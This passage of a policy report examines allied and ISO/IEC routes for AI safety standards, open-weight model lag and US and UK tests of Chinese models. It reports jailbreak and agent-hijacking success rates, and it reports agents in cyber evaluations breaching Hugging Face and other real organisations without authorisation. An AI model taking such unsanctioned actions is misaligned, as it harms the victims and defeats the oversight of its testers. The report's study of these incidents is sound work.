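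The claim about rival *standards* has less support so far. A clear example would be a WAICO test for dangerous capabilities that contradicted the Network's guidance, especially if member states wrote it into law. China's own national AI standards are a more likely source of competition. China would probably have written them anyway for its domestic market, but WAICO's training programmes could spread them. Engineers who learn to test models with Chinese tools may keep using those tools in their own countries, even if no treaty requires it.

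### Can quality and market power replace participation?

Defenders of small venues can reply that most users of a standard, including TCP/IP, had no part in making it. Market power can also get a standard adopted, as in the Brussels effect. A company in Chile that wants to sell an AI product in Europe has to follow European rules, whether or not Chile had a vote on them. Good test methods can spread without pressure. A Brazilian laboratory, for example, could download the Network's guidance and find it useful.

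A measurement method can work equally well in states that had no part in writing it. If keeping the final test questions separate makes scores more reliable, it does so in every country, and anyone who doubts this can check. Some safety practices have already reached companies in states that had little say over them. For example, China's Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments.

Market power has less influence over a country with a large market and its own developers. A Chinese company that sells mainly at home loses little by ignoring a European rule. Even a company that depends on foreign sales may follow the rule only for the models it exports.

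High-quality standards are less persuasive to outsiders who can't check them. If British testers declare a model safe after a secret biological test, Brazil can't simply repeat the test, so it has to trust the people who chose the questions and judged the answers. Because nobody in Brazil could see the questions, improving them would not build that trust, but including a Brazilian expert with security clearance on the review panel could help.

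Thresholds raise a different problem, because good science can't determine how much risk people should accept. A country with its own AI industry might accept some extra danger for the profits. A country with weak hospitals and no AI companies would share the danger, since a pandemic crosses borders, but get much less of the money. It could accept every measurement in the standard and still reasonably object that other people had chosen the limit.

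## What happens when a frontier developer stays outside the allied standards?

The harm from an unsafe model can reach countries that had no part in building it, so an allied standard protects its members less well when a capable developer ignores it. How much protection is lost depends on the kind of risk.

### Three ways that separate efforts combine

Safety is partly a public good, a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the supply of such a good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules to this one:

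- **Sum:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Every contribution adds to the total, as when neighbours give money for a park.
- **Weakest link:** X = min xᵢ. The lowest contribution sets the level for everyone. If each farmer on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch.
- **Best shot:** X = max xᵢ. Only the highest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it.

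Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* uses X for the benefit available to everyone and xᵢ for member i's contribution.

Misuse of downloadable models is close to the weakest-link case, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that is capable enough and badly protected. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair failed safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Better safeguards at OpenAI or Google don't prevent misuse of another company's model that people have already downloaded.

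Accidents roughly add up across companies. If one company's agent damages a hospital's network, that harm adds to whatever happens elsewhere, and every company that becomes more careful lowers the total.

A new evaluation method is close to a best-shot good. If one institute works out how to run the biological test described earlier, every laboratory can copy the method, including those outside the alliance.

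Real risks rarely fit one rule exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats the weakest-link and best-shot rules as extremes and also analyses "weaker-link" cases, in which low contributions matter most but the others still count. Misuse of downloadable models is probably a weaker-link case. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, so a less able attacker may still turn to a commercial chatbot, whose safeguards could stop him.

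The rules also affect who contributes. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody else can make up for a low stretch of flood wall, whereas under best shot, one good vaccine is enough for everyone. But an AI developer outside the standards has less reason to take care over weakest-link risks than a farmer behind the wall. The farmer suffers from his own neglect, while the developer earns money from an early release and other people bear most of the harm.

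### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, five developers follow an allied standard and a sixth does not. Before the standard, each of the five had a 2 per cent chance of causing a severe incident in any year, and the sixth had a 5 per cent chance. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one severe incident in a year was 1 − (0.98⁵ × 0.95), or 14.1 per cent.

| Case | Each insider | Outsider | At least one incident |
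|---|---|---|---|
| No common standard | 2% | 5% | 14.1% |
| Only the insiders improve | 0.5% | 5% | 7.4% |
| Only the outsider improves | 2% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Everyone improves | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| The insiders improve and the outsider gets worse | 0.5% | 8% | 10.3% |

In this case, partial membership nearly halves the total risk and achieves about three-fifths of the reduction that full membership would bring. Waiting for the outsider to agree would mean going without that reduction for as long as the talks lasted.

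But the outsider then accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining risk, so stricter rules for the insiders achieve little. Halving the insiders' risk again, to 0.25 per cent each, would lower the total only from 7.4 to 6.2 per cent. Bringing the outsider under the standards instead would lower it to 3.0 per cent.

Competition could make the outsider more dangerous. If the standard delays the insiders' models or makes them refuse more requests, some customers will go elsewhere, and the outsider may release sooner to win them. In the last row of the table, the outsider's risk rises to 8 per cent, which cancels over two-fifths of the insiders' gain. The risk would have to reach about 12 per cent to cancel the whole gain. The outsider could also become safer without joining, by using test methods that the insiders have published.

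The calculation assumes that incidents are equally bad and unrelated, but a flaw in software that several developers use could cause incidents at all of them in the same year. The calculation also assumes that each developer creates risk independently, which fits accidents better than deliberate misuse. An attacker turned away by the insiders can download the outsider's model instead, so the insiders' better safeguards might only change which model he uses.

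### How far behind are downloadable models?

A model from a developer outside the allied standards poses a misuse risk only if it can do something dangerous. The strongest downloadable models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). These models all trailed the best closed American models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects its estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in *Open-weight models*. It put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months by May 2026, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as a slight widening. The four-month lag was equivalent to 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI found a lag of six to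 seven months in October 2026.

UK AISI measured a cyber lag of 4–7 months in July, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and also tested the models in simulated corporate networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. UK AISI puts less weight on the network result because it used few networks.

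One organisation found that the gap had widened slightly and the other found that it had narrowed, but both may be right because they measured different skills in different models. A lag measured in months also changes whenever someone releases a strong model. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but it had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

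The lag between the best closed models and downloadable ones gives defenders time to prepare. A bank, for example, has perhaps half a year to repair its systems before attackers can download a model roughly as capable as today's best closed models. It could have less time if an allied standard delayed closed models by three months while Chinese developers carried on as before.

Chinese developers that stay outside the allied standards might not be able to carry on as before, though. On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was weak at writing cyber exploits. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, delaying the American models would delay the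 Chinese ones too.

A lagging model can still be dangerous. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A low price can add to the danger. UK AISI estimated that a long attack on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

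### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, which has a mandate to assess foreign AI, has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models.

| Models | Date of test or report | Design | Main capability result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
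| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Eight benchmarks in four fields | 40% on the Cybench hacking tasks, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus tests of safeguards and hijacking | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with UK AISI | 41 exploit tasks and a simulated network | No complete exploits, against an average of 20 for the best models |

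Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was roughly level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old. In mathematics it almost equalled the best American model, scoring 97 per cent against 100 on one set of competition problems. It did much worse on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, scoring 44 per cent against 78.

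CAISI combined the results using a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty. The chance of success depends on the difference between the two. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the ability scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

Safeguard results varied more among the Chinese models. In the 2025 tests, CAISI found that R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work.

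GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it, and it refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused to work on exploits when the request didn't sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

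*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In a simulated corporate network, the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no defenders. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

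### Are the tests fair?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI's results a political framing. He introduced the first DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It notes that the gap between the US and China widens in CAISI's chart but stays roughly constant in the Artificial Analysis index.

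CAISI's choice of what to publish may be a bigger problem than its scores. Officials told it in June to stop publishing assessments, but it released the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports in July, so the halt evidently had exceptions. If the exceptions cover only Chinese models, readers will learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

Still, CAISI has published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, though in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive. It also said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model when it was released. UK AISI's separate tests partly support CAISI's results, since both institutes judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be close to those of Opus 4.6.

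One technical objection is that CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its service, while the American models in the safeguard tests had their companies' filters switched on. This is a reasonable way to find out what an attacker can get from a download, but a poor way to judge how carefully Z.ai protects its paying customers. Another objection is that Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. Small differences on that benchmark mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on it in one July report and 24 per cent in the other.

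CAISI's eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro was also twice the four-month gap that Epoch AI reported for downloadable models in the same month. Private tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Outside companies also sometimes host Chinese models badly, according to the same analysis, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. CAISI guarded against this by hosting V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

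### What Chinese developers and agencies do

A developer outside the allied venues may still be subject to domestic safety rules. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI capable of influencing public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. American federal testing is voluntary, so the Chinese requirement is formally stricter. But the assessment covers matters such as "core socialist values", discrimination and reliability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and recommends that regulators also require evaluations for catastrophic risks.

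Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the risks they found. In July 2025, five more companies signed a revised version that added a promise to assess the risks of misuse in "frontier fields". The wording is vague, and the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote set no threshold at which a company must hold back a model.

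The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025, is much closer to Western company frameworks. For cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, it sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A model that nears a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on release or further development. One biological red line concerns lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful agents, and the framework names benchmarks for testing this. Other developers can choose to use the framework as a template.

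Government-linked bodies have done some related work. A non-binding framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks of AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested fifteen models that write code and rated two high-risk, partly because of a simple uplift test that measured how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from them.

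The state benchmark announced in July 2026 seems to have a different purpose. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the industry ministry was recruiting companies and experts to build it. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. An existing Chinese standard for generative AI also lists 31 risks in five areas, so the benchmark may be meant to test compliance with it. None of the six headings mentions weapons or loss of control, although tests for jailbreaks would be relevant to both.

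Outsiders have trouble checking how well any of this works. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. A foreign government could reasonably treat DeepSeek as riskier because the results are unpublished, without concluding that the company does no testing.

### Is the weakest developer Chinese?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated the following month and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Agents from Google and Meta also reached real systems without authorisation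 in 2026. AISI, itself an evaluator, disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have published safety frameworks, but these incidents still happened. The invented example may therefore be too favorable to insiders in assuming that they start with lower risks than the outsider.

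The incidents do not show that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones, either. The American companies have more capable agents and have disclosed their failures, while a Chinese company could have had a similar accident without telling anyone. In November the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

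The Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped to limit the damage from one of the American failures. Hugging Face used it in its defence during the OpenAI breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the AI-risk non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. They could both be right about different victims, since Hugging Face, unlike most hospitals, has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack.

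Which developer is weakest therefore depends on the danger. For misuse of downloadable models, it is probably a Chinese company currently, because Chinese companies publish the most capable weights. One release could change this, since OpenAI has also published weights and the White House's testing framework excludes open models. For accidents with very capable agents, the documented failures involve American developers. For theft, the weakest developer is whichever one guards its weights worst, and a thief who published them would make a closed model downloadable.

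This makes a large difference to what an allied standard can achieve. If one of the five insiders in the invented example had the 5 per cent risk and the outsider had 2 per cent, the total would still start at 14.1 per cent, but a standard that brought every insider down to 0.5 per cent would cut it to 4.4 per cent, compared with 7.4 per cent when the outsider was the riskiest. To get that result, the standard would have to change how the riskiest insider runs its tests, and published frameworks had not done this well enough by the summer of 2026.

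## Can allied practice later become an ISO/IEC standard?

Incubation means developing a practice in a small venue before submitting it to a universal body. It could combine the speed of an allied venue with the standing of ISO/IEC, provided the wider membership accepts what the small group has written. Countries have tried this in computer security, with one success and one failure.

### The routes into ISO/IEC

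The simplest route is an ordinary proposal with a nearly finished draft attached. A national body, or an outside organisation with the highest liaison status, submits it, and the working group then corrects that draft instead of starting from an outline. The proposer can also ask for a Technical Specification, which skips the 12-week enquiry ballot. The final vote on one Technical Specification, an overview of AI testing, ran for eight weeks, from 9 June to 4 August, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025).

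Until October 2026, finished documents had two faster routes to becoming international standards. Under the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) process of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, an outside consortium could gain recognition and then submit its own specifications for a vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (1999) set a target of about eleven months for this. Newberry (2023), in *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission*, compared the three-month PAS ballot with 24 to 36 months for normal development. The other route, the fast-track procedure, let national bodies and some liaison organisations send an existing document straight to the enquiry ballot. ISO/TC 154's *Re-submission of ISO/NP PAS 15000-1 and ISO/NP PAS 15000-2* (2019) records that one committee agreed in 2019 that OASIS, an industry consortium, would use the fast-track procedure for two specifications.

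A single adoption process replaced both on 5 October 2026, under the rules that ISO announced in May.

| Route | Who can use it | Votes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary project with a mature draft | National bodies and liaison organisations with the highest status | The usual ballots | Much of the drafting |
| Technical Specification | The same | Two-thirds of P-members voting, on the proposal and on the final draft | The enquiry ballot as well |
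| Adoption proposed from inside the committee | A P-member, the secretariat or a liaison organisation with the highest status | Two-thirds of P-members voting in a 4-week ballot, then the 12-week enquiry ballot | Nearly all the drafting and the committee stage |
| Adoption proposed by a recognised submitter | An outside organisation that the committee has approved in an 8-week ballot | The same two ballots | The same, less 8 weeks for a newcomer |

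The two adoption ballots and six weeks for publication add up to 22 weeks, or about five months. That figure excludes the time the outside organisation spent writing the document, so incubation mostly moves the slow work to a smaller group.

In exchange for this speed, members lose most of their power to change the text. If a document passes and the comments can wait, the committee publishes it and keeps the comments for a later revision. If the text needs immediate changes, the adoption ends, and the document can continue as an ordinary project only if its owner agreed to that when submitting it. Under ISO/IEC rules, the committee's chair decides with the secretariat whether comments can wait, after consulting the chief executive's office. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, so if China objected to a document from an American-led forum, an American organisation would help decide whether the objection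 could wait.

The Network of AI safety institutes has no liaison status in SC 42, but any P-member could propose the Network's guidance for adoption if the Network consented. If 36 P-members voted in the first ballot, the proposal would need a two-thirds majority of 24 votes. The Network's nine member countries could cast at most nine, so at least 15 other countries would have to vote in favour. The Network would keep the copyright in its own version and could still offer it for free. The Frontier Model Forum could apply to become a recognised submitter, but approval would also take a two-thirds vote.

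### How the Common Criteria became an international standard

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for judging whether a computer system was secure enough for government use. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom later combined their own criteria into a European set, and Canada wrote its own. A manufacturer selling one product to several governments could therefore face several different evaluations.

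In 1993 Canada, the four European countries and the United States began merging their criteria. NIST and the NSA represented the United States. The group finished version 1.0 of the Common Criteria in January 1996. An ISO/IEC working group had been working on its own criteria since 1990 but had made slow progress, so the six countries gave it their drafts. ISO/IEC circulated version 1.0 to its members as a committee draft that year. After trial evaluations, comments and a major revision, ISO/IEC published the text as ISO/IEC 15408 in December 1999.

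The standard contains a catalogue of security requirements and seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly someone has checked a product, from basic testing at level 1 to formal mathematical methods at level 7. It does not fix how secure a product must be. A government or another buyer chooses the requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall. The manufacturer then states what its firewall does, a laboratory checks those claims, and a national authority issues a certificate.

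Only this method moved to ISO/IEC, and a smaller group of states still decides whose certificates to trust. In October 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to recognise each other's certificates. A wider arrangement followed in 2000 and now has around 30 members. Existing members must approve new ones, and a country that wants to issue certificates must show that its authority is competent. A member can still refuse to rely on a foreign certificate when the product will protect classified information.

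China adopted the text without joining the recognition arrangement. It issued a national version, GB/T 18336, in 2001 and has updated it since. Chinese and German evaluators can therefore use the same concepts and levels, but neither country has to accept the other's certificates. Chinese companies can also apply to authorities in the member countries for certification, and Huawei has had products certified in Spain.

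The same division could work for the biological test described earlier. ISO/IEC could publish the rules for designing the test and reporting the result. Britain and the United States could accept each other's results, and China could use the same rules in its own laboratories, but Britain would not have to trust Chinese certificates.

The precedent is less encouraging about speed. The merger and the ISO/IEC process took more than six years, and evaluators had already used the Orange Book for a decade before that work began. Common Criteria evaluations can also take many months and apply to a particular version of a product, which would be a serious drawback for a model updated every few weeks.

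### Why ISO/IEC rejected Simon and Speck

The NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2013. Both encrypt data in fixed-size blocks and are meant for small, cheap devices. Simon works best in hardware and Speck in software. In October 2014, ISO/IEC's information security subcommittee, SC 27, began considering them for its standard on lightweight encryption. Two of the NSA's designers became the project's editors, which made them responsible for answering objections to their own work.

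Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had hidden a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that ISO/IEC had standardised. According to participants, when experts raised this at a meeting in 2015, an NSA delegate replied that the agency had apologised and that it was time to move on.

Opinion did not follow political alliances in the first consultation, where the United States and Russia supported the ciphers while Germany and Norway opposed them. Reuters later interviewed a dozen current and former delegates, and iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row* reports that the NSA's presence and Snowden's revelations had made some delegates suspicious. Wccftech's *NSA Tried to Push Global Encryption Standards* quotes Reuters as saying that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew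 how to break them.

The NSA could have reduced this distrust by explaining its design. Cipher designers usually describe how they tried to break their own work and why they chose its settings. The NSA at first declined, arguing that this was not the designers' job. When it circulated an explanation in 2017, critics found that its security section mostly repeated outsiders' research.

One dispute concerned the safety margin. A cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the margin is the share of rounds that the best known attack does not reach. The NSA claimed margins of about 30 per cent on average and over 25 per cent in every case. Experts combined figures from the NSA's own document and found margins of at most 18.2 per cent for Speck, and of 12.5 to 27.8 per cent for all but one version of Simon. The NSA replied that the experts had misread the document, and it lowered one of its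 estimates of how far attacks could reach. It refused to say whether it had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, or whether it knew of others.

| Committee ballot | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Second, 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Third, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

The second ballot passed the two-thirds mark, but the objections continued and the working group asked for a third draft. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted for another draft and four abstained. SC 27 later confirmed the cancellation. The working group stated that the ciphers lacked the level of confidence a standard needs, but that it was not judging their security.

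In the first ballot, 26 countries abstained, more than voted either way. Many national bodies lacked the expertise to judge a cipher, so a few countries decided the result. Even fewer countries have people with experience testing frontier models, so a ballot on a frontier AI test would probably depend just as heavily on a few specialists.

The ciphers may have been sound. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier doubted that they contained a backdoor (Schneier 2018, *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*), and Neal Ziring of the NSA called them good ciphers with solid security, according to Tech Monitor. Most of the detail about the closed meetings comes from the NSA's critics, such as the Belgian delegate Tomer Ashur, so the agency's conduct may look worse than it would in a neutral record.

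A sponsor that loses the trust of one committee can sometimes succeed in another. In November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan meeting, ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology in many wireless tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The Simon standard belongs to a different subcommittee, SC 31, which confirmed it in April 2024, according to the standards catalogue Genorma.

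### Would members accept a secret AI test?

A secret AI test would require more trust than Simon or Speck did. Both ciphers were public, and academics spent nearly five years attacking them. If the NSA proposed a standard based on its classified cyber benchmark, delegates from other countries could not examine the questions. They would have to trust that the tasks were realistic, the scoring was correct and the NSA had not favoured American models.

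American sponsorship would raise the last of these doubts in particular. According to NIST (2026), CAISI's aims include tracking strategic competition with China and shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. CAISI's tests may still be excellent, but a Brazilian or German delegate would have good reason to ask how it chose them. A Chinese agency that proposed its own benchmark would face the same question.

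An evaluator can answer much of it without revealing anything dangerous. It can explain what kind of attacker the test represents, how experts selected the tasks, how often two graders agreed and what scores skilled people got. Experts in SC 27 wanted this sort of reasoning when they asked why the NSA had chosen a certain number of rounds. If an agency can't give such reasons safely, it would do better to keep the test for its own use than to propose it as a standard.

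### Singapore's project on testing generative AI

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, the project on testing models that generate text, is the best current example of allied AI practice being developed into an ISO/IEC specification. Singapore proposed it while leading parts of the Network's joint tests. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, lists the project as starting on 12 September 2025 in a working group that SC 42 shares with SC 7, the subcommittee for software and systems engineering. The specification was still an early draft in June 2026.

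Enterprise Singapore described the document as a new international standard, but it is a lower-ranking Technical Specification. ISO's new rules allow extensions only for International Standards and their amendments, so the specification has a firmer deadline. If the 36-month limit runs from the project's start date, the specification must reach approval by September 2028.

The specification will cover red-teaming, benchmarking, and how to interpret and document the results. Benchmarking compares a model's answers with criteria set in advance. According to the proposal in BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, red-teaming here means attacks through prompts. It excludes attacks such as data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data.

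The proposal's link with the Network is limited. It cites the first two joint tests, along with a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute, only as examples of institutes combining several kinds of assessment. The third joint test, on agents, was published after the vote on the proposal. Enterprise Singapore says the work builds on Singapore's own AI Verify toolkit, its programme for trying out AI assurance, and a "Starter Kit" for testing applications built on language models.

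*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers readers to the same Starter Kit for advice on matching tests to business objectives. So the guidance and the specification share a source, which is a weaker connection than one being based on the other. Since SC 42's working drafts are not public, outsiders can't check whether the specification includes what the Network learned about lenient graders or software that misreads answers.

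Singapore's approach still avoids the NSA's main mistakes. Singapore's testing tools are public, the country has no leading frontier developer to protect, and it brought the idea to SC 42 before the text was finished. Chinese experts can comment on the drafts on the same terms as other countries' experts. A standard that resembles Singapore's own toolkit would help Singaporean testing companies, but other members can see that interest and allow for it.

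### NIST's zero drafts

The United States is trying a more open form of incubation. In March 2025 NIST announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", thorough early texts that it will propose to a standards organisation, which need not be ISO/IEC. NIST first asks people which topics matter most, then publishes an outline for comment, writes a draft and revises it after further comments. It expects the standards organisation to change the text again.

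NIST chose two topics for the pilot. One is public documentation for AI models and datasets, with templates that list what developers should or could disclose. The other is a general framework for testing and evaluating AI. NIST released the documentation draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September for the next revision. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) adds that the templates could help organisations that lack the resources to write their own.

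The work has been fairly slow. Sixteen months after the announcement, the testing framework was still an outline, and neither draft had reached a standards organisation. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST plans to submit the texts "at an advanced stage", so shorter committee work may later make up for some of this time.

The testing draft will explain how an organisation should set objectives and relate its tests to them, but it will not cover specific test methods. That scope suits SC 42 but leaves out most of what makes a frontier evaluation difficult. Anyone can email suggestions to NIST, and these become part of the public record. This process is much more open than the NSA's was, although NIST still decides what goes into the text.

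### When a transfer is likely to work

A method should be stable enough to still be useful when the committee finishes its work. W3C, which develops many of the web's standards, sends ISO/IEC only its most stable specifications, those with no problems in use, according to W3C's *Selection Process*. The rule in the Network's guidance that evaluators should keep some test questions untouched until the final run would probably meet that requirement, but a fixed limit on an agent's tokens would not, because more capable agents might benefit from a higher one.

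Members also need to see the reasons for a method and enough results to check them. This seems to be their main safeguard against the other problems, since a country that can repeat a test can find out whether it is unstable or biased. The Network's reports on its joint tests are unusually good material for a proposal because they describe mistakes as well as scores.

A proposal is stronger with several sponsors, especially if their interests differ. The Common Criteria merged three sets of rules, from the United States, Canada and Europe, so no single country could present its own as the obvious choice. A proposal from all the Network's members would look less like an American or British project. Support from Brazil or India would probably add more than support from another close ally, because it would show that the method makes sense to people outside the group.

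Finally, the sponsor should have no hidden advantage. Companies in standards work regularly promote methods they already use, and delegates can allow for that open advantage, but not for a weakness that only the sponsor knows about or test questions that its developers have already seen. For a benchmark, the sponsor could declare who had access to the questions and let another country's laboratory run the test independently.

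### What may never move to ISO/IEC

Thresholds are the hardest part to transfer, because they depend on how much risk a country will accept. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* gave safety thresholds as an example of a standard best suited to like-minded countries. But the Common Criteria suggests a partial solution. ISO/IEC standardised a scale of seven levels and left buyers and governments to choose which one they required. An AI standard could define levels of help that a model gives a weapon-maker, from repeating a textbook to guiding a novice through every step, and each government could decide the level at which a model should not be released.

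Even a scale of danger would be difficult to agree on. Unlike the assurance levels, which describe what evaluators did and are easy to check, it would describe what a model might enable someone to do. Experts could disagree about whether a model belonged on level 3 or level 4, and its release might depend on the answer.

Hazardous test content cannot realistically become part of an ISO/IEC standard. Drafts in the ordinary process circulate too widely, and the adoption process is open only to documents that the originating organisation has already published.

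### Are latecomers offered a finished text?

Critics of incubation can object that it gives outsiders a vote but little influence. By the time Indonesia sees a proposal, the founding group has chosen the subject, the vocabulary and the structure. Indonesian experts can correct a paragraph but will find it much harder to add a danger that the group never considered. During the work on Simon and Speck, the editors told objectors that the decision to include the ciphers had already been made, although Germany and Norway had opposed it from the start.

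The adoption process makes this objection stronger, because a country that wants substantial changes usually has to defeat the document to get them. The process may also be open to legal challenge. ISO maintains that it meets the WTO's requirements on consensus, but the Appellate Body's ruling on tuna labels required openness at every stage of a standard's development. A government could argue that it was shut out of the stage that mattered. No WTO panel appears to have ruled on this argument for an adopted AI standard, so its chances are uncertain.

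Members can reopen any clause in an ordinary ISO/IEC project, which addresses much of the objection. The Common Criteria went through several revisions while ISO/IEC members were commenting on it. Latecomers can also benefit from a mature draft, because a country with two AI experts may find it easier to improve a tested method than to help invent one. Countries can adopt the resulting standard, as China did with ISO/IEC 15408, without accepting the founders' other arrangements.

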